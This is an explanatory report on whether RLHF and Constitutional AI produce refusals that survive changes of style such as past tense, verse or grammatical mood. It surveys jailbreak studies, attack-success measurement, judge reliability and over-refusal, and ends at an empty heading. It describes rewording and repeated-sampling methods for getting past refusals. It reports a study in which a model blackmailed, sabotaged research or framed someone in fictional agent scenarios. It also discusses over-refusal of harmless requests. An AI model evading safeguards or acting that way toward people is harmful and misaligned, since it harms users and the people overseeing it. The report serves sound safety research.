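# Do RLHF and Constitutional AI Produce Refusals That Are Robust to Input Style?

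## What it means for a refusal to be robust to style

Companies train language models to refuse certain requests, which means declining to give harmful help, such as help with weapons, fraud or harassment. Models learn to refuse during post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Two well-known post-training methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards replies that people prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises, revises and ranks replies by written principles, replacing human labels of harm. Whichever method a developer uses, the training data can include only some of the ways to ask for something harmful. Refusal therefore depends on generalising from a few examples of each harmful behaviour, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize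 to the Past Tense?*

A cake can stand in for the harmful thing. Someone might type a command: "Write instructions for baking a layer cake." The same person might ask a question in the past tense: "How did people bake layer cakes?" Or they might send a couplet:

> Two buttered tins, an oven burning low:
> tell me what makes the golden layers grow.

Suppose a developer wanted its model never to give out cake recipes. If the model answers the question or the couplet with a full recipe, including quantities and an oven temperature, the change of wording has defeated the refusal, because the user gets exactly what the command asked for. But the model could fairly answer the question with a paragraph about kitchens before electricity, or the couplet with a remark about baking powder, without breaking the developer's rule.

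Some small differences in wording ought to change a model's answer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. Treating both alike would be a mistake. Rhyme, tense and politeness, however, do not on their own change what a person could do with the reply.

### Style, encoding and translation

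A style shift changes the wording or form of a request and is meant to keep its meaning. This report counts verse, tense, tone and grammatical mood (whether a sentence is a command, a question, a statement or a hypothetical) as style. It excludes ciphers and translation, although researchers often test them alongside style shifts.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote each of 440 unsafe instructions in 20 ways. Six of the rewrites were writing styles such as slang, misspelling and technical vocabulary. Others were persuasion techniques, which add content such as arguments or claims of authority, and the rest were encodings and translations. Encodings need separate treatment because a model that fails to decode a request can appear to refuse it. Most models could not decode requests in Morse code or a simple letter cipher and answered with nonsense, which *SORRY-Bench* scored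 as refusal. Their rate of harmful answers therefore fell by 15 to 68 percentage points, although they had become no safer. GPT-4o, which was better at decoding, gave more harmful answers under two of the four encodings.

A model can also give fewer harmful answers to a translated prompt because it doesn't understand it. In Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, three older models with a poor command of those languages gave far fewer harmful answers than in English, while several newer ones gave far more. A past-tense question in plain English avoids this problem. Verse avoids it only partly, since a weak model may miss the point of a metaphor. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one possible reason why the smaller models in its tests tended to refuse more poems than larger ones from the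 same developer.

A single stylistic rewrite can change several things at once. Going from "Write instructions for baking a layer cake" to "How did people bake layer cakes?" changes the tense, but it also changes the grammatical mood, from a command to a question. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, noticed this flaw in the past-tense experiments of Andriushchenko and Flammarion. They wrote each of 100 harmful requests in eight grammatical forms, including present, past and future questions, so that they could vary tense while keeping mood fixed. Phrasing a request as a question raised the rate of harmful answers by itself, and using the past tense raised it further.

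The training register is the kind of wording in which most harmful requests appear in the safety training data. It is usually assumed to be plain, direct prose. The narrower claim that it consists of commands is harder to support. In three public post-training collections, Klerings and colleagues found that between 59% and 87% of prompts ended in a command, depending on the collection and the training stage. In two of the three, however, the safety portion was more evenly split between commands and questions. A request is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the examples seen in training. When outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, they usually infer that a request is out-of-distribution from the model's behaviour. Andriushchenko and Flammarion appropriately say only that they "believe" past-tense requests are out-of-distribution for refusal training.

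### When a rewrite changes the meaning

A style shift is meant to keep a request's meaning, but a rewrite may change it. A past-tense question can be a sincere request for history. It can also change what is being requested. For example, someone who wants an article written but asks how people used to write such articles may get advice on article-writing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found this with OpenAI's o1 models. The automatic scoring recorded high success, but many of the replies were what they call "dual-use", giving generic information instead of the article or detailed recipe originally requested.

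Their scoring rule addresses part of the problem by having the grader compare the reply with the original request rather than the reworded one. A complete recipe in reply to the question about cakes therefore counts as a failure, even if a historian might have asked the same question. But if the grader is lenient about detail, it can also count a general answer to a general question as a failure to refuse. The rule also scores a vague, harmless reply to a vague couplet as safe, even though the model didn't refuse and might have answered a clearer poem in full. Drift in meaning can therefore raise or lower the measured failure rate.

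A request's meaning is harder to preserve when it is turned into verse than when only its tense changes. Bisconti and colleagues had a language model turn 1,200 harmful prompts into poems, with instructions to preserve the task, and discarded the fewer than 1% that no longer fitted their original category of harm. This check is coarse, because two requests can both concern privacy and still ask for different things. They concede that "minor semantic drift is inherent to versification". In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, report that such poems are on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. In a small experiment on 30 pairs, they added rhyme to prose prompts that a model had refused, and 7 of the 30 then drew unsafe answers. The cause turned out to be the wording rather than the rhyme itself, because fitting in the rhyme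 had meant replacing words that typically trigger a refusal with milder ones. So when a poem draws an unsafe answer and the prose version does not, the verse form is only one possible cause, and a prose paraphrase with the same mild vocabulary would be a useful control.

### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

The standard measure of failure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, so a lower ASR is safer. When each request gets one reply, the ASR is the number of unsafe replies divided by the total number of replies.

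It becomes less plain when researchers allow several attempts. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same request can meet a refusal on Monday and an answer on Tuesday. Many experiments count a request as a success if any one of k attempts works. Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets a harmful answer. Each attempt then fails with chance 1 − p, all k fail with chance (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

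1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 20, this comes to about 64%, so a model that refuses 95% of the time will more likely than not comply at least once in 20 attempts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same across attempts. It also describes a single request. If p varies between the requests in a test set, putting the average into the formula gives the wrong answer. For example, 100 requests could have an average p of 5% in different ways. If every request has p = 5%, about 64 will have succeeded at least once after 20 attempts each. If five requests always succeed and the other 95 never do, only five will have succeeded.

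Real results lie between these extremes. Past-tense rewording of harmful requests succeeded against GPT-4o 57% of the time on the first attempt and 88% within 20 attempts. If every request had a p of 57%, the second figure would have been practically 100%, so some requests must have been much more resistant than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread by drawing each request's p from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many requests have a p close to zero. A small α means that many requests do, so more attempts break the remaining refusals only slowly. The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the number of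 attempts. In the paper's tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that was weaker on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

A one-attempt rate and a twenty-attempt rate are thus different quantities, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing them tells us very little. They sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unmodified requests from a Llama 2 model, at a setting that makes output very random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, while the study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for single answers. The increase came from repeated sampling, but it could have been mistaken for the effect of a clever rewording. Any claim about style therefore needs a plain-prose baseline with the same number of attempts.

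Another weakness is that some of the same 160 requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, did not break the companies' rules under any reasonable reading. Answering a harmless request is correct, so a high ASR on such requests does not measure safety.

### Judge models

These experiments produce tens of thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so researchers use a judge model, itself a language model, to label most of them as safe or unsafe. The labels depend on the judge's criteria. Xie and colleagues count a reply that opens with an apology and then supplies the harmful content as fulfilling the request, and they count a "Sure" followed by nothing useful as a refusal. WildGuard, the judge that Klerings and colleagues used, labels refusal and harm separately, so a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training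 Data* (2026) notes. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusal on a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, where the model turns down even safe related requests or scolds the user.

The measured success rate depends on what the judge counts as a success. For past-tense requests to GPT-4o, the 88% figure came from GPT-4 as judge, while a Llama-3 judge instructed to require specific harmful detail gave 65%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times. Three automatic evaluators found at least one success for 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests, while manual inspection found at least one for about 42%. Repeated attempts magnify judge errors because a single false positive is enough to count a request as a success. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies has about an 18% chance of flagging at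 least one of 20 independent safe replies.

A judge that is somewhat too strict or too lenient across the board would do limited damage to comparisons. The more serious risk is a judge whose errors vary with the thing under test. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

where a is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. They give an example of two models that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the mix of errors differs, the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. The same could happen between prose and verse if a request in verse tends to get a reply in verse and the judge handles poems badly.

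There is evidence that judges react to style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of a model's output could increase a judge's miss rate on harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that adding a stock refusal phrase to the start of otherwise unchanged harmful replies flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude's. The choice of judge therefore matters a good deal, and such errors would hide failures. Checks against human labels help. Bisconti and colleagues collected 2,100 human labels on 600 replies and report strong agreement with their panel of three judges. Klerings and colleagues checked 120 replies and found 91.7% agreement. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard had recorded a refusal where the human saw compliance.

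### Over-refusal

A model can get a low ASR by refusing too much. If it refused every poem, it would score zero on harmful verse, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted help with a sonnet. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it typically happens when the request looks dangerous on the surface. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. XSTest, a common test set, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

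When one of the two error rates falls, the other tends to rise. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense refusals, and the attack stopped working, but the version trained with the largest share of refusals also refused 61% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. A similar pattern appears across grammatical forms without any extra training. Klerings and colleagues found that a small Gemma-2 model refused all 100 harmful requests written as commands and 76 of them written as hypotheticals. It also refused 25 of 100 harmless look-alikes written as commands and 8 written as hypotheticals. The higher refusal rate for harmful commands is therefore partly due to a greater tendency to refuse commands of any kind.

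Measuring robustness to style therefore requires knowing both how often harmful requests in a given style succeed and how often harmless requests in that style are refused. Many experiments measure only the first. Bisconti and colleagues, for instance, tested harmful poems but no harmless ones, so the low success rates they found for some models could reflect either good judgement or a general tendency to refuse poems. Older over-refusal tests do not fill this gap. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that six recent models score close to perfect on them, but such scores reveal little about how a model treats a harmless request in an unusual style.

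With both measurements, we can test whether a model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones when only the wording changes. It is harder to determine whether training with Constitutional AI makes refusals more or less robust than training with RLHF, because commercial models from different developers also differ in their data, their size and the filters around them.

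## How RLHF teaches a model to refuse

Standard RLHF has four stages. People write example replies for a model to imitate, then compare replies the model produces. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score replies. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then shifts the first model towards replies that score well.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI followed this sequence to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They put helpfulness first during training and did not yet try to teach refusal. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and when users asked for toxic text, its replies were much more toxic than GPT-3's. A month later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning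 from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic applied the approach to harmlessness, so their work is the better guide to how refusals arise.

### Examples and comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example replies by raising the probability of each word in the example, given the words before it. InstructGPT's SFT set had about 13,000 prompts, with replies from a team of about 40 contractors. To teach refusal this way, a developer pairs harmful requests with polite refusals. Bai and colleagues skipped this stage and started from a model they had trained to behave as if every request followed a set of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

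Comparisons, unlike examples, include bad replies. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. At Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn to continue with. They picked the more helpful reply when collecting helpfulness data, but for harmlessness data they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. The core dataset held 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

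Picking the worse reply let workers explore a model's weak spots, but it also made the conversations get worse, so the model learned what to avoid and very little about how to answer a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues thought that a flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. Some of their early models were so cautious that they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They point out that a flat refusal takes little sophistication, since the model only has to learn to classify requests as harmful. If that is right, a refusal is only as robust as the classification behind it, which the model learns from the requests the workers happened to type.

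### Who wrote the harmful requests

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) documented Anthropic's red-teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, almost all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who produced 38,961 attacks. Each attack was a chat, usually of one to four turns. The researchers gave workers example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack, but the instructions did not specify a style.

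About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so the phrasing habits of a few people dominate the data. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which encouraged speed. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for a group and changing only the group and the term's first letter each time. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get harmful code. In their own informal tests, they found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was a successful type of attack, but the released data had no examples of it.

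They sorted a sample of the attacks by topic of harm rather than by wording, so we can't tell from their analysis how many were questions, in the past tense, or in rhyme. Poems were probably rare, because someone paid a fixed sum per batch has little reason to write one. InstructGPT's prompts, which came from customers and contractors, were also mostly plain. Over 96% of the data was in English, and most prompts stated the task directly, as in "Write a story about a wise frog".

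Bai and colleagues used a large language model to write more prompts, showing it about ten good human-written queries at a time and having it continue the list. This added 369,000 prompts to the 137,000 from the original data. But a model continuing a list tends to stay close to the existing items, so the extra prompts probably added less variety of style than one might expect from their number.

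### The reward model

The reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and gives out a single number. For each comparison, training tries to make this loss small:

−log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse))

Here x is the prompt, y_better is the reply the labeller preferred, y_worse is the other reply, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, and log is the natural logarithm. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse)) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer y_better.

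For the developer who wants no cake recipes, the prompt might be "Write instructions for baking a layer cake", and the labeller prefers a refusal to a recipe. Suppose the reward model starts by scoring the refusal 0.2 and the recipe 1.2. The difference is −1, so the estimated chance that a person prefers the refusal is 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the refusal's score and lowers the recipe's. If they reach 1.7 and −0.3, the difference is 2, the estimate rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. The estimate and the loss depend only on the difference, so adding five points to both scores would change neither.

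No labeller in this example compared replies to a couplet about cakes. The reward model will still score such replies, but the scores depend entirely on how it generalises from other prompts. Bai and colleagues did not expect their reward models to agree with people on dialogues quite different from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group almost as well as those of labellers within it (69.6% against 72.4%), but this tested generalisation to new labellers, not to new wording.

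Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran a test of that kind in *reWordBench*. They rewrote the prompts and replies in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, in ways that shouldn't change which reply is better, and measured how often a reward model still ranked that reply first. Guessing would give 50%. On the safety questions, the accuracy of a reward model with ordinary training fell from 84.6% to 75.3% across all the rewrites, and paraphrasing alone lowered it by 11.8 points. Since they paraphrased the replies as well as the prompts, the prompt's wording accounts for only part of the drop.

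Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. On the safety questions, paraphrasing lowered this model's accuracy by only 3.9 points. But it started lower than the ordinary model, at 78.9%, so it finished about two points ahead on paraphrases and about two points behind across all the rewrites. The rewrites included typos, back-translation and jailbreak templates, but not verse or changes of tense, where the losses could be larger or smaller.

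### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the last stage the model receives prompts, writes replies and gets a score for each from the reward model. Training adjusts it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy, π, is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started as. E is the average over training prompts x and the policy's replies y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own replies, where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives reply y to prompt x. The coefficient β sets how heavily drift counts against the reward. This penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of reply on which the reward model is accurate (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*) and stops it from collapsing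 onto a few high-scoring replies.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose that only two replies are possible, a refusal and a recipe, that the starting model refuses 2% of the time, and that β is 0.25. For the plain command, the reward model scores the refusal 2 points above the recipe, and the best policy refuses 98% of the time. If the reward model only partly detects the request in the couplet, it might score the refusal only 0.5 points above the recipe, and the best policy would then refuse 13% of the time. If the two scores were equal, it would refuse 2% of the time, the same as before training.

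Even this requires the couplet to be among the training prompts. The objective averages only over prompts in the training set, so if no requests in verse appear there, training neither rewards the model for refusing them nor penalises it for answering. How the model responds to verse then depends on what it learned from prose.

InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues showed this with hand-picked prompts and did not measure how often it worked. They also showed only that helpfulness carried over, and nothing in the training objective guarantees that refusal will carry over as far. If it doesn't, the model will be able to answer unusual harmful requests but will not be trained well enough to refuse them.

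In practice, training does not simply converge to the best policy. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight at 0.001, so low that they suspected the penalty might be unnecessary. A penalty this small gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's mistakes. To check for this, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of the two. The two reward models gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples their scores diverged, and the reward model that had not been used to train the policies gave the lower ones. Larger reward models were more robust.

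Bai and colleagues also tried to detect harmful prompts by measuring how far each prompt's internal representation in the model lay from those of ordinary helpful requests. Given one harmful and one helpful prompt at random, the detector placed the harmful one further away about 85% of the time with no harmful examples to train on, and 94% of the time with ten. A filter like this might catch a harmful couplet, but it would probably also flag many harmless ones, because it measures how unfamiliar a prompt is.

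### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. They rearranged the formula for the best policy so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy itself: β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

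−log σ(β log[π(y_better | x) / π_ref(y_better | x)] − β log[π(y_worse | x) / π_ref(y_worse | x)])

Before training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by increasing the refusal's probability relative to the recipe's.

DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it can learn only from prompts that come with a comparison of replies. Reinforcement learning can also use unlabelled prompts, like the 369,000 that Bai and colleagues generated. A developer with harmful poems but no comparisons could therefore use them in reinforcement learning, though the result would depend on how well the reward model scores replies to poems. Some evidence suggests that DPO's implicit reward generalises worse than a separate reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey,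 cites an accuracy drop of up to 7% on replies from a different model. That result concerns unfamiliar replies, and the effect of unfamiliar requests might be different.

### Rule-based rewards

Human comparisons are a slow way to convey a detailed refusal policy. Anthropic had already dropped them for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* (2022). At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, kept a reward model that knew only about helpfulness and added a second score based on explicit rules:

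R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i φ_i

Most of the φ_i are probabilities that a simple statement is true of the reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user". Another language model, the grader, estimates these probabilities. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights w_i so that, for a request the model should refuse, a brief refusal scores higher than a preachy one and both score higher than a harmful answer. They needed only 518 human-labelled replies, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

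They compared this with training on helpfulness data alone and on helpfulness data plus human safety comparisons. The first two columns come from human evaluators, and the third comes from automatically grading replies to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | WildChat replies without disallowed content |
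|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The human comparisons thus produced the safest model, but it also over-refused more. A model trained with the first version of these comparisons had refused every harmless prompt in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons for harmless prompts, only a third of which included a refusal as a bad example. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. This imbalance had its effect even though safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set.

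Later systems also reward the model for answering harmless requests. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that when training used only harmful prompts, the reward quickly levelled off and replies got shorter, so the final method adds harmless prompts with their own helpfulness reward. *RAPO* (2026) gives a judge model separate instructions for harmful and harmless prompts. The written criteria for the reward model in *RM-OPD* (2026) include a warning that refusing is not automatically safer.

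Mu and colleagues also varied the mix of prompts during reinforcement learning. As the share of safety-relevant prompts rose, the model became safer and over-refused slightly more. The biggest improvement was in the style of its refusals, which became brief and stopped lecturing. In a second experiment, they changed the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Neither experiment varied how the requests were worded, so they don't show whether training on more safety prompts in plain prose would improve how a model handles requests in verse.

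An automatic moderation model helped select the 6,700 safety-relevant conversations, and automatic labels determined which requests the rule-based model should refuse. These labels matched human ones for about 90% of the requests marked for refusal and 85% of those marked for an answer. If a harmful poem were labelled harmless, the rules would penalise the model for refusing it. The WildChat test would be unlikely to expose this error, because the same moderation model selected the test's unsafe prompts.

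## How Constitutional AI teaches a model to refuse

Constitutional AI keeps most of the RLHF pipeline but no longer uses people to label harm. Anthropic's researchers, who introduced the method in *Constitutional AI*, wrote a short list of principles in plain English, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them. People still labelled helpfulness.

The researchers objected that nobody can work out the combined effect of the tens of thousands of human labels used in RLHF, and that changing the goal means collecting new ones. Their earlier assistant also gave flat refusals, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They wanted the new model to refuse harmful requests and explain why.

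### Criticising and revising

The first stage begins with a model that Anthropic trained by RLHF on helpfulness data alone, so it readily gives harmful answers. Suppose the developer who wants no cake recipes sends it the command "Write instructions for baking a layer cake", and the model replies with a full recipe. The developer then asks the model to point out anything in the reply that would help someone bake a cake, and it lists the quantities and the oven temperature. Next, the developer asks it to rewrite the reply without them. In the new version, the model might decline to give a recipe, explain that cake is bad for people's teeth, and suggest a fruit salad.

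Each principle pairs an instruction to criticise a reply with an instruction to revise it. The researchers wrote 16 principles for this stage and ran four rounds per prompt, drawing one principle at random for each round. Many of the principles overlap. Most name broad kinds of harm, such as racist, dangerous or illegal content, and one concerns whether the reply suits young children. In a sample about shoplifting, the first revision already advises against theft and mentions food banks, and the next two add little. The fourth, written after a criticism about what young children can handle, omits the point that theft is illegal.

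The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model with no post-training on the prompts paired with the revised replies from all four rounds. They left the criticisms out of the training data, so the model learned to produce the refusal without the steps that led to it. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's replies to 135,296 ordinary prompts written by people.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. When the researchers skipped them and asked directly for a revision, small models produced more harmful revisions, but large ones did about as well. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores, but it made the replies more varied.

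### Ranking pairs of replies

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. Another model, the labelling model, reads the conversation, both replies and a principle, then answers a multiple-choice question about which reply is better. The researchers wrote 16 principles for this stage too and again drew one at random each time. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

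A human labeller simply picks a reply, but the labelling model gives a probability. If P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that it answers "A" and "B", the label is

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Say reply A refuses to give the cake recipe and reply B contains it. If P(A) is 0.63 and P(B) is 0.07, then p is 90%. The reward model then trains towards 90% where a human choice would have set the target at 100%. Its loss for this pair is smallest when it scores the refusal above the recipe by

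log(p / (1 − p))

which is about 2.2 points. Now suppose the request is the couplet about buttered tins, and the labelling model is barely more inclined to pick the refusal, at 55%. The gap shrinks to 0.2 points. The same reward model also learns from human comparisons for helpfulness, where a full answer presumably tends to win. A faint preference for refusing the couplet could therefore lose to a stronger preference for answering it.

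The researchers got much better results from these graded labels than from all-or-nothing ones. They also had the labelling model reason step by step before it chose. The model usually stated its choice in the reasoning, which pushed p close to 0 or 100%, and models trained on such labels gave more extreme replies. Limiting p to between 40% and 60% helped, and it also caps the target score gap between two replies at about 0.4 points.

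The researchers trained the reward model on 182,831 of these machine-labelled comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF, with the settings Bai and colleagues had used.

The table follows the cake request through standard RLHF and through Constitutional AI.

| Step | RLHF | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Write instructions for baking a layer cake" | The same |
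| Example to imitate | A person writes a refusal | A model writes a recipe, criticises it and revises it into a refusal |
| Comparison of replies | A person picks the refusal over the recipe | A labelling model favours the refusal, using a written principle |
| Labels for helpfulness | From people | From people |
| Reinforcement learning | Against the reward model | The same |
| Typical refusal | "I can't answer that" | Declines, mentions teeth and suggests a fruit salad |

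The last row depends less on who does the labelling than it might seem. The flat refusals arose because labellers preferred them, so a developer using RLHF could ask labellers to reward explanations and would probably get them. A constitution could also call for curt refusals. Developers can therefore get any benefit of explained refusals with either method.

### Where the harmful prompts came from

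The first stage used 42,496 harmful prompts written by people and 140,335 written by a pretrained model that had seen a few examples. The human-written prompts came from the red-teaming documented by Ganguli and colleagues, so they reflect the phrasing habits of the same few prolific workers. For reinforcement learning, the researchers added 491,142 model-written harmful prompts and 474,300 model-written prompts for helpfulness. People wrote 23% of the harmful prompts in the first stage and about 6% of those in reinforcement learning.

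To make their comparisons fair, the researchers used the same prompts for every reinforcement learning run, including the RLHF ones. If the Constitutional AI models had handled verse better, the prompts in that stage could not have been the reason. But the Constitutional AI runs started from the model already trained on revised replies, while the RLHF runs started from a pretrained model. A difference between the final models could therefore come from the revisions, the labels or both.

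### What the original experiments tested

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations in which two models replied at every turn, and chose the reply they preferred. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. At a given level of helpfulness, the workers found the Constitutional AI models less harmful than the RLHF models.

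The instructions for this test favoured Constitutional AI. When two replies were equally harmless, workers were to prefer the one that explained itself over the evasive one. The RLHF model's reward model was trained on older comparisons, made under instructions that probably favoured evasiveness. The RLHF model's harmlessness score even fell late in training, and the researchers suspected this was because it was becoming more evasive. So part of Constitutional AI's measured advantage probably reflects how the models refused rather than whether they gave harmful help.

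A second test is less exposed to this problem. The researchers sampled 256 replies to each of 64 held-out harmful prompts and had another model predict how harmful a person would rate each conversation, from 0 to 4. Both the RLHF model trained for harmlessness and the Constitutional AI models became less harmful during training. The researchers warn that the scores may be poorly calibrated because the workers who provided the underlying ratings may have used the scale differently.

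Neither test deliberately varied style. The crowdworkers' conversations were new, but the researchers describe them as "similar in distribution" to the training data. A worker could have typed a rhyming request, but the results aren't broken down by wording, so they can't show whether rhyme made a difference.

The researchers also checked whether language models could judge replies well enough to act as labellers. They used 438 pairs of replies, including 217 new, harder pairs with subtler harms and cases where a harmless, helpful reply should be preferred to an evasive one. Large models did well, particularly when they reasoned first. The trend suggested that models somewhat larger than Anthropic's biggest, which had 52 billion parameters, would match reward models trained on human labels. Because the pairs tested fine judgements about replies, a labelling model could do well on them and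 still misread a request written in verse.

*Constitutional AI* lists robustness among the remaining problems. The researchers hoped that training with much more automated red-teaming could make models "essentially immune to red-team attacks", but they didn't try it in that work.

### Why it might generalise better across styles

The most practical argument for Constitutional AI is that it lowers the cost of training on varied styles. To train a model to refuse harmful requests written in verse, a developer needs harmful poems and judgements of the replies to them. RLHF requires a person to read every pair of replies, whereas with Constitutional AI one model can write the poems and another can label the replies. Adding requests in the past tense or a polite tone then costs little more than computing time. Anthropic's researchers used this approach to get a large number of prompts, but they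 don't describe any attempt to vary the style.

Explained refusals could make it easier to train on many more attacks. If a reward model scores flat refusals highly, heavy training on harmful prompts tends to produce an assistant that refuses too much. This is less likely with an assistant that stays engaged and explains its objections, so the researchers expected to be able to scale up red-teaming. It is unclear whether this would hold for training on thousands of harmful poems, because the model might learn to lecture users who write harmless poems too.

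Another argument is that the principles describe the harm without specifying how a request for it is phrased. A rule against cake recipes covers a recipe however the user asked for it. The labelling model also has an easier task than the model in training, because it can see the reply, while the model in training has to recognise the request before writing anything. The labelling model may not recognise a couplet about golden layers as a request for a cake recipe, but a list of ingredients with an oven temperature is hard to miss. This is a good reason to expect accurate labels for unusual requests, but a weaker reason to prefer Constitutional AI, since human labellers also see the reply and can spot a recipe just as easily. Written principles add a stated standard for every comparison, whereas two crowdworkers might each follow their own idea of harm.

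Training on refusals that give reasons may also tie refusal more closely to the content of a request and less to its style. A model only has to classify a request as harmful to refuse it flatly, but to write that cake is bad for people's teeth, it has to identify cake as the problem.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional scenarios where it worked as an agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well only reduced this to 15%. The team then generated new replies with extra instructions about values such as honesty and respect for rules, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved the same way in these replies but more often explained the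 ethics of its choice, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had the same number of examples.

This is probably the best evidence that explanations improve generalisation, but it doesn't show whether the improvement would extend to harmful requests written in verse. The scenarios tested what the model did when it faced a temptation of its own, and the wording of users' requests did not vary. The new scenarios also resembled the test scenarios, so the experiment shows only that explanations improved generalisation within one kind of situation.

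### Why it might not

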